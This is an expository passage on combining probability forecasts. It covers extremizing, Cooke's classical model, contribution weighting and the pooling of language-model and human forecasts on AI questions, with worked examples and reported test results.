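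A modest amount of shared evidence removes most of the need to extremize. If ten forecasters each see 5% of the evidence, the extremizing factor is about 14 when they share none of it, 1.9 when any two share half of what they see, and 1.1 when they share 90%. These factors apply to probit scores, which convert probabilities with the normal curve and behave much like log-odds.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar conclude that the extremizing factor should generally rise with the number and diversity of forecasters, and fall when they collaborate or use the same sources. In their data, forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly needed less extremizing, although the researchers had expected expertise to raise the factor. One explanation is that well-informed people have much of their evidence in common. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing,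 since the members knew a lot and worked together.

They tested their model on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 international events, of which 23 happened. The model estimated the amount of shared evidence separately for each event, using only the forecasts. Its average Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the log pool and 0.132 for the linear pool. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one badly missed question can add 0.008 to the average.

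Their method assumes that forecasters who share most of their evidence will give similar forecasts, which suggests extremizing less when a group agrees closely. But people can disagree about the same evidence. The XPT's participants exchanged arguments for four months and remained far apart, so a model that attributes every disagreement to separate evidence would extremize their forecasts too much.

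### Choosing the baseline

Extremizing away from 50% assumes that the forecasters would have said 50% before seeing their evidence. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time and the pooled forecast is 30%. The forecasters have apparently found reasons to think this event is more likely than usual, so combining their evidence should push the forecast above 30%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 raises the forecast to 46% if the baseline is 10%, but wrongly lowers it to 22% if the baseline is 50%.

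*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* defines extremizing as moving the average forecast away from the base rate, and antiextremizing as moving it towards the base rate. On several public data sets, the paper's method antiextremized in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

A small example shows why this can be right. If the base rate is 20% and two forecasters with independent evidence report 10% and 40%, the linear pool is 25%. The correct forecast is 23%, slightly closer to the base rate, because one forecaster's evidence against the event nearly cancels the other's evidence for it. Extremizing the average away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would give 16%.

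If a group has answered many similar questions, one can estimate the baseline from its record. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proposes using either the average of all past forecasts or the average of the outcomes. Both require that the new question resemble the old ones.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

Metaculus has enough resolved questions to compare these choices. The scores below come from 899 yes/no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. The extremized pools apply Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to log-odds.

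| Pool | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log pool, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log pool, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Extremizing away from 50% improved the log loss by 0.019, and extremizing away from 36% instead improved it by another 0.011. The 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known in advance. Forecasters might have been able to guess it roughly, since the running share usually stayed between 28% and 37%.

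The factor from the theorem did about as well as the best factor in hindsight, which was roughly 1.55 and gave a log loss of 0.350. Larger factors were riskier. In an earlier comparison on 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged but raised the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386, because a few confident forecasts were wrong.

Before extremizing, the log pool's log loss was 0.022 lower than the linear pool's. When each pool was extremized by its own best factor, the gap shrank to 0.005. Most of the log pool's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from its more extreme forecasts, which extremizing a linear pool can also produce.

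The gain from extremizing may not last. By Metaculus's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterward. A stricter test chose the extremizing factor from the previous 100 questions each time and applied it to later ones. Over the latest 200 or so questions, the extremized pool did only slightly better than the log pool and the median. Forecasters on the site can see the community's forecast, so they may already have taken one another's evidence into account.

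### Extremizing forecasts about AI

Extremizing would have worsened the pooled forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The log pool of the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% is 4.5%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 1.0%. AI did win gold, so the log loss rises from 3.1 to 4.6. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for two experts, 1.29, would have given 1.9% and a log loss of 4.0.

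One surprising outcome doesn't prove that extremizing was a mistake, since events with a probability of 1% sometimes happen. But over many questions like this one, reporting 1.0% instead of 4.5% would improve the average log loss only if fewer than about 2.3% of the events happened. To justify extremizing, a forecaster would have needed a reason to think even the superforecasters' figure was not too low.

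The baseline matters too. The same factor of 1.5 raises the forecast from 4.5% to 9.2% if the baseline is 1%, but lowers it to 3.0% if the baseline is 10%. No AI system had won gold before, so there was no past frequency to use, and either baseline was defensible.

Extremizing would have helped on some other resolved AI questions and hurt on others. The XPT's probabilities for the actual MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores were too low, and extremizing away from 50% would also have lowered them further. LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and it did so in 2026. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the experts' median on that question from 60% to 65% and improved its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. On AI Digest's three questions about OpenAI's danger ratings, the same factor would have worsened the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. These questions are too few to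 estimate a factor from.

The case for extremizing a pooled forecast about AI is strongest when the forecasters have separate evidence, the base rate is known, and the group has been underconfident in the past. Employees of different AI companies may have separate evidence, because each has seen test results that the others have not. Panel members who rely on the same papers and benchmark scores have little separate evidence. Repeated runs of one language model share nearly everything, so their agreement is no reason to extremize, although the model may need recalibrating for other reasons.

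When forecasters share some of their evidence, the baseline should be the probability that the shared evidence supports, as in the corrected formula for the multiplicative pool. If published evidence supports a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, and two insiders with independent private evidence each say 30%, extremizing by a factor of 2 gives 42% with a baseline of 20%, but 16% with a baseline of 50%.

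Some short-run AI questions have a usable base rate, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. For example, forecasters can count how often a new model has beaten the previous best score on a benchmark within three months, or how often companies have met their announced release dates. These frequencies may change quickly as AI improves.

The available evidence doesn't show a general pattern of underconfidence about AI either. An underconfident group's 80% forecasts come true more than 80% of the time, and its 20% forecasts less than 20% of the time. The XPT's participants instead underestimated progress, giving low probabilities to AI advances that happened. The ranges that individuals gave in AI Digest's survey were close to calibrated overall.

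Extremizing a forecast of dates is also risky because it narrows the whole distribution. Suppose a pool gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2060. Applying a factor of 1.5 at each deadline changes these to 11%, 50% and 89%. The median date stays the same, but the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and the chance that it arrives after 2060 or never both fall by almost half. Forecasters who disagree about how AI progress works have given no evidence to justify this extra confidence. A factor above 1 is easier to defend for a series of short-term AI questions on which the same group has already proved underconfident.

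## Weighting forecasters by track record

Extremizing changes how confident a pooled forecast is without changing how much weight each forecaster gets. If some forecasters are reliably more accurate than others, we could instead give them more weight. But it is hard to tell skill from luck, especially on AI, where most forecasters have few scored predictions.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and other subjects.

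Each expert answers seed questions as well as the questions the analyst cares about. Seed questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question.

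Those three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, compares these probabilities with where the true answers fell. If there are N seed questions, pᵢ is the expert's probability for interval i, and sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in it, the mismatch is

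D = 2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)).

An interval with no answers adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's ranges were almost certainly wrong.

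The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that includes the true answer and every expert's quantiles, then extends it a little at both ends. If rᵢ is the share of this range that lies in interval i, the expert's information on the question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) over the four intervals. The score is the average over all seed questions.

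Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The combined forecast is a linear pool of the experts' distributions with these weights. Some analysts use a cutoff of 1% or 5%. Others choose the cutoff that gives the pool itself the highest combined score (calibration times information), which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

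### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer ten seed questions about AI test scores, which run from 0 to 100. To keep the information scores simple, suppose their ranges always lie in the middle of the scale. A's ranges are 50 points wide from the 5% to the 95% quantile, B's are 40 and C's are 20. The cutoff is 5%.

| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
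|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.251 | 59% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

C has the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. Calibration usually determines the weights, as it does here, because it varies by several orders of magnitude within a typical panel, while information rarely varies by more than a factor of three.

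Suppose A, B and C give probabilities of 20%, 50% and 95% that AI will do most AI research by 2030. Equal weights give a pooled probability of 55%, and the classical model gives 32%.

These weights are fragile. If one more answer had fallen above A's range, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24 and A's weight from 59% to 34%. The pooled forecast would have been 40%.

### Tests on new questions

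Cooke found that performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 53 of 58 studies. But the weights were tested on the same seed questions used to set them, so this does not show that the advantage carries over to new questions.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights produce better forecasts than equal weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the performance weights from the rest, and used them to forecast the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

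In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that this test is biased, because removing a question favors the experts who got it wrong. His later work illustrates the bias with coin tosses. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If we weight the experts by the probability they gave the results, they get equal weight. If we remove one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the other's weight. The pool then gives heads a 68% chance and the removed tail 32%.

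The bias is large only because one question can change the weights so much. That instability is also a problem for anyone who uses the weights. Cooke himself notes that removing one of ten seed questions commonly changes the pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to forecast the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested 33 newer studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pooled forecasts on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, a result that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies,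 and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights won on the combined score because their distributions were narrower. In the 33 studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. But equal weights had the better average calibration score on new questions in the 49 studies, 0.54 against 0.43.

The test may also be too lenient towards narrow ranges. Many of the studies had about ten seed questions, which leaves only two for testing. On two questions, an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time would average a calibration score of 0.33, compared with 0.56 for a calibrated expert. If the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high, they would outscore the calibrated expert by 0.65 to 0.56. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*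 (Cooke, 2013) gives average calibration scores of 0.23 and 0.50 for five questions, so the calibrated expert would score higher, by 0.50 to 0.46.

Colson and Cooke cite an analysis that does not depend on the combined score. Across 62 older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million test forecasts. These forecasts reuse the same few hundred questions many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent forecasts would be.

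Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in accuracy only because of luck. They repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. Accuracy varied more within real panels than within shuffled ones, so at least some of the differences reflect skill. Cooke estimates that luck could still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that unequal weights would help much, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply, objected that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the question. The later tests weaken their objection to unequal weights in engineering and health, where seed questions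 closely resemble the questions of interest. The objection remains strong for AI risk, where it is unclear what a good seed question would be.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Clemen also asked whether the classical model gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke shows that with a cutoff, honest reporting is the best strategy in the long run, but the model scores an expert's answers as a set, so the expert may gain by misreporting one of them. If the true values for ten questions all fall inside an expert's ranges, five above the expert's medians and five below, the calibration score is 0.55. Deliberately giving a range that misses one true value raises the score to 0.68.

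Scores such as the Brier score avoid this problem, but Cooke thinks they reward the wrong thing. He compares two weather forecasters who each use the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster predicts. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when they give one above 50%, it always does. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke warns against relying on the second forecaster, but their forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could correct them. For yes/no questions about AI, the ability to separate the two outcomes seems more valuable than calibration alone.

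### Weighting people by what they add

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) weights forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's forecasts. A forecaster's contribution is the crowd's average score with them minus its average score without them, where higher scores are better. Forecasters with negative contributions get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their contributions.

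Suppose nine people give an event a 30% chance, a tenth gives it 80%, and the event happens. The linear pool is 35%, with a Brier score of 0.42. Without the tenth person, the pool would have been 30%, with a score of 0.49, so that person improved the score by 0.07. Each of the others made the score slightly worse. If the event had not happened, the tenth person would have made the score worse by 0.03. Contribution therefore rewards people who disagree with the crowd and are right, while someone who is accurate but always agrees with the crowd gets little credit.

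Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events, using forecasts from 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. They calculated the weights for each event from all the others. Converted to Brier scores, the results were:

| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 220 positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| The same 220 people, weighted equally | 0.135 |
| All 420 people, weighted equally | 0.163 |
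| 220 people with the best past scores, weighted by score | 0.199 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past score | 0.227 |

Weighting by past score did worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen explain that most people do well or badly on the same questions, so past scores do little to distinguish them. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so a good score could partly reflect a choice of easy questions. A panel on AI can avoid this bias by comparing people only on questions they all answered.

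A stricter test on 90 later events based the weights only on events that had already resolved. Contribution weights lowered the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121 (lower is better) and did better on 71 of the events, but they worsened the average score on the 16 economic events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) found in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* that the method also worked in a geopolitical tournament over several years, even when they simulated people dropping out or trying to mislead the crowd.

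A good record on one subject may not carry over to another. In a second study, of professional economic forecasters, 27% made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, and 41% on only one. They had almost no skill at predicting growth, so there may have been little skill to carry over. But inflation and growth are more alike than next year's AI test scores and the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

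### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists often find that simple averages do as well as more sophisticated weights, and they call this the forecast combination puzzle. One reason is that the best weights are often only slightly more accurate than equal ones, and errors in estimating them can reduce accuracy by more than that.

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give an average with an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. If we estimate the weights from past errors, and those errors are normally distributed, we need about 23 past questions before we can expect the estimated weights to do as well as equal ones. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, we need about 119.

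We can compromise by moving only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. For two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and ten past questions, moving about 30% of the way works best. But the best fraction depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill, which we also have to estimate.

Yes/no questions require even more data. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, over three times the gap between the linear pool and the log pool on the Metaculus questions. If the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions needed for a gap of 0.02 to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance is

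n = (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)² ≈ 216.

Even with 216 questions, random variation would hide a true difference of this size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 441 questions.

Only four of the XPT's 38 resolved questions concerned AI performance, and the AI Digest results described earlier cover ten questions. With 38 questions, two forecasters' scores would have to differ by almost 0.05 for the difference to be statistically significant.

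AI questions also tend to resolve together, because one good model can beat several forecasts at once. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the XPT's four AI questions count as 1.6. With a correlation of just 0.1, no number of questions can count as more than ten. To learn who is better, a panel therefore needs questions about different aspects of AI, spread over several years.

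Weighting forecasters can help even before we can tell with confidence who is better. Budescu and Chen's volunteers had answered only 23 questions on average, but errors in individual weights partly cancel when the weight is spread across more than 200 people. They would cancel much less in a panel of five AI experts.

### Seed questions for AI risk

A panel could use short-run questions about AI as seeds, such as the best score on a benchmark in six months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, or an AI company's revenue. These test whether forecasters understand the pace of AI progress. To test their views about danger, the panel could ask how often a new model will evade monitoring in a safety test, or how many serious incidents companies will report in a year.

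Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose choosing early indicators that are strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to each other. Nobody can measure how strongly an indicator is related to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the choice depends on experts' judgment. If the people who choose the indicators already share a view of AI risk, the weights may favor forecasters who agree with them.

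A seed question also has to draw different answers from the forecasters. Such questions are hard to find because the people most and least concerned about AI risk have given similar answers to many short-run questions.

Karger and colleagues also suggest reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group. This gives a score within days, even for questions about 2100. They consider it an imperfect substitute for real outcomes and would trust it only where it also predicts measurable results. Weighting forecasters by these scores has a serious drawback, because if both groups underestimate AI, whoever best predicts the shared mistake scores highest.

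### Experts or superforecasters

We can also weight whole groups. On the XPT's AI questions, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four results. If we treat the groups as rival models with equal starting weights and multiply the ratios of their probabilities, we get about 65 to 1, which gives the experts 98% of the weight. But this treats the four results as independent. If they count as only one observation of average strength, the ratio is 2.8 to 1 and the experts get 74%.

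Both figures are rough and apply only to AI benchmarks. Good benchmark forecasts are a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, but not necessarily about whether it will cause a catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

A panel could weight forecasters differently on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and on whether it will cause a catastrophe if it does. Suppose experts put these chances at 80% and 10%, while superforecasters put them at 40% and 1%. If experts get three quarters of the weight on arrival and half on danger, the pooled chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and causes a catastrophe is 70% × 5.5%, or 3.9%. If they get three quarters on both, it is 5.4%.

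Choosing superforecasters for an AI survey is a form of performance weighting. Colson and Cooke note that selecting superforecasters gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in the original forecasting project, which concerned current events. The XPT is therefore one test of performance weights on AI forecasts, with seed questions from another field. The superforecasters beat the public overall but did not beat the experts on AI benchmarks, so a record in geopolitics seems to show general forecasting ability but does not replace following AI.

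### How the make-up of a panel sets the weights

Giving each person equal weight still gives the larger group more influence. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the XPT had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Dropouts, most of them experts, reduced the experts' share from 53% to about 41%. LEAP's 339 experts would have 85% of the weight if the institute pooled them with its 60 superforecasters.

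Suppose every expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and every superforecaster put it at 0.12%. The pooled forecast would depend heavily on who was in the panel:

| Panel | Experts' share | Linear pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT at the start | 53% | 10.6% | 20% |
| XPT after dropouts | 41% | 8.2% | 0.12% |
| LEAP | 85% | 17.0% | 20% |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

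In this example, dropouts reduce the median from 20% to 0.12% even though nobody changes their forecast. The linear pool moves much less because it depends on each group's share, not only on which group has the majority.

Equal weight per person makes sense if everyone's errors are independent. But people in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other, so the three-hundredth expert adds much less than the third. If individual errors have a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ within a group, the error variance of the average of n people is

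σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose experts and superforecasters are equally accurate as individuals, and errors in one group are independent of errors in the other. The best weights then depend on ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors within each group. With 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, the experts should get 85% of the weight if ρ is zero, but only 55% if ρ is 0.05. At 0.5, the two groups should get almost exactly equal weight. If each group has its own shared outlook on a question, equal weight per group is therefore usually a better starting point than equal weight per person.

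Weighting by group requires us to decide how to define the groups. If we split LEAP's experts into computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists and give each group the same weight as the superforecasters, experts get 80% of the total weight. The split is worth making only if the four professions' errors are largely independent, and we have little reason to think so, because their forecasts are similar on most LEAP questions.

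## Combining language models, trend models and people

Track-record weights are hard to estimate for AI experts because each expert has few scored forecasts. Language models can answer thousands of questions, so we can estimate their weights much better. But different models tend to make similar mistakes, which limits how much pooling them can improve accuracy.

### How accurate language models are

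In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI having surpassed the superforecasters.

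Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have also answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

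Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots (automated forecasting systems) the same questions at about the same time. In summer 2026, ten of its professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). For an event that happens, the score is

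100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The bots would score −0.26 for giving 49.9% to an event that the professionals gave 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to giving 41% when the professionals gave 50%.

A difference this small doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. In spring 2026, the bots scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots did better in another Metaculus contest that summer. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading that contest on August 20 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.

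### Why models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and the systems built on them often search the same news. Many of these systems also use the same underlying model. When Metaculus surveyed the outside bot makers in its spring contest, the ten highest-placed respondents all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine reported using GPT-5.4.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest off-the-shelf models make tightly correlated predictions. This is a problem for pooling because when one of these models is wrong, the others are often wrong in the same direction. Agreement alone is not a fault, since two perfect forecasters would always agree.

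Shared evidence distorts the multiplicative pool most, because the pool counts that evidence once for every model. If five models read the same news report and each move from 50% to 70%, the pool gives 98.6%.

The linear pool, the log pool and the median avoid this, but adding more models improves their accuracy only a little. If each model has a typical error of 10 percentage points and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, averaging two models reduces the typical error to 9.5 points. Averaging five reduces it to 9.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 9.0. At this correlation, any number of models is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent ones.

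A weaker model can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes are different. Suppose the best model has a typical error of 10 points, and we can add one of two others:

| Added model | Its typical error | Correlation with the best model's errors | Error of the simple average | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good, very similar | 10.5 | 0.95 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
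| Clearly worse, less similar | 13 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

A simple average of the best model and the similar model is slightly less accurate than the best model alone, and even the best weights gain almost nothing. Adding the less similar model helps, but only if we give it about 25% of the weight instead of half. In general, a weaker model should get some weight only if the correlation between the two models' errors is below the better model's typical error divided by the weaker model's.

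Aitchison and colleagues studied which models to use when a forecaster can get only a few model forecasts per question. They tried every way of splitting five or fewer forecasts among the available models. The best combination of five came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting. Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model made the predictions least like the others'.

### Pairs of weaker models

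In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one whose forecast we don't have. We might not have it because the strongest model is too expensive, or because an organization can use only models that run on its own computers.

The researchers grouped 70 models with ForecastBench forecasts into 16 overlapping groups. Each group contained 7 to 18 models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In each group, they used the model with the best Brier score as the benchmark and formed every possible pair of the others, which gave 1,121 pairs across all groups. They learned each pair's weights on half of the questions and scored the pool on the other half.

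The learned linear pool is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1,

where the weights can't be negative but need not sum to one. The learned log-odds pool is a weighted multiplicative pool, whose weights need not sum to one either. The table compares these rules with their equal-weight versions.

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | Pairs at least as good as both members | Groups with a pair that matched or beat the benchmark |
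|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Simple mean (linear pool) | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Log pool | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |

Learning the weights mattered much more than choosing between the two equal-weight rules. A pair could also succeed without a model close to the benchmark. In 15 of the 16 groups, some pair came within 5% of the benchmark's score even though both of its members were more than 5% worse. Larger pools helped little. With the learned linear pool, at least one pair succeeded in 11 groups, at least one set of three in 12, and at least one set of four or five in 11.

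The learned linear pool may have an advantage in correcting miscalibration, which has little to do with combining forecasts. If two models both give 50% to events that happen 40% of the time, a linear pool can correct this with weights that sum to 0.8. The log-odds pool can't, because 50% has log-odds of zero, which stays zero under any weight. The calibration results fit this explanation. The learned linear pool was at least as well calibrated as the benchmark for 69% of pairs, compared with 26% for the learned log-odds pool and 28% for the ordinary log pool. However, Peng and colleagues found in a control experiment that recalibrating the models individually could not generally account for the success of the pairs.

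The 28.1% is hard to interpret because the researchers chose both the benchmark and the eligible pairs using scores on the test questions, which nobody could have known in advance. A model that comes first on a particular set of questions has probably been lucky as well as good, so the benchmark was unusually hard to beat. The figure of 11 out of 16 is biased in the pairs' favour, because it counts a group as a success if any one of its roughly 70 pairs did well. Someone who picked a pair at random would usually have done worse than the benchmark.

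The split between training and test questions was also lenient. ForecastBench includes combination questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in one but not the other. The main test assigned the parts of these questions to the training or test set at random, so the weights could have been fitted to one part of a question and scored on another. A stricter test would fit the weights to earlier questions and apply them to later ones, as an organization would have to do.

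The gains were especially common in finance, where the benchmarks' Brier scores ranged from 0.210 to 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. In politics they ranged from 0.075 to 0.111. Pairs may have succeeded more often in finance because the benchmarks there were weaker.

### Learning from disagreement

A weighted average gives each model's forecast a fixed weight, whatever the other models forecast. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested a rule without this restriction, a neural network that combined the probabilities from 15 models into a single forecast. Douven also tested a logistic regression, which can weight the models unequally but can't respond to particular combinations of forecasts. Comparing the two helps to show whether the network's extra flexibility improves the forecasts.

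Both methods were more accurate than the individual models and the classical pools, according to Peng and colleagues' summary. Douven also searched for a simple formula that would reproduce what the network had learned, and this identified disagreement among the models as an important source of the gain. For example, suppose two models both give 70% on one question, but give 45% and 95% on another. The linear pool averages each pair to 70%. If the models are less reliable when they disagree, a learned rule can move the second forecast closer to the base rate.

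When a model is tested on past events, its training data may include the outcomes, a problem that tests on people mostly avoid. A pool that learns from such questions could give the most weight to the model with the most recent training data instead of the best forecaster. Douven therefore scored the learned rules only on questions free of this contamination.

### When a larger team does worse

In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like giving 44% to an event that the professionals gave 50%. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

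In its spring contest, Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have made this comparison unfair. Metaculus had used this method since early 2025, and presumably chose the summer team the same way.

In the spring results, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Metaculus found that scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then leveled off at around 50 bots. A team of four scored best, but the differences between small teams were too small to show that four is the best size.

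For yes/no questions, these teams used the median, which follows the majority. Suppose ten good bots have found a relevant news story and give an event 70%, while 264 others have missed it and give 40%. The median of all 274 is 40% and the linear pool is 41%. Neither rule can recover the better forecast when so few bots hold it, so the important step is selecting the bots before pooling them. Budescu and Chen's weights worked well when spread across 220 volunteers, but their method had already removed the people who made the crowd worse.

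### Recalibrating the pooled forecast

If a pool has been consistently overconfident, underconfident or too high, we can correct it using past questions. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, replaces the pooled log-odds L with

recalibrated log-odds = a + b × L.

The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to give the best log loss on questions with known answers. Forecasts become more extreme if *b* is above one and less extreme if it is below one, while *a* shifts every forecast up or down. With *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 1.2, for example, 20% becomes 13%, 50% becomes 45% and 80% becomes 81%.

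This recalibration is extremizing with both the factor and the baseline learned from data. In the example, it is equivalent to extremizing by a factor of 1.2 away from 73%. It is more flexible than applying a fixed factor around 50%, and it can also reduce confidence if past forecasts were overconfident. It should come after pooling, because a pool of calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated itself.

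Recalibration has produced small but useful gains in tests. When Metaculus recalibrated individual bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain for a pool could be different. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a system tested on 177 past Metaculus questions, improving its Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. That moved it from slightly behind the human crowd, at 0.0952, to slightly ahead. But they did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

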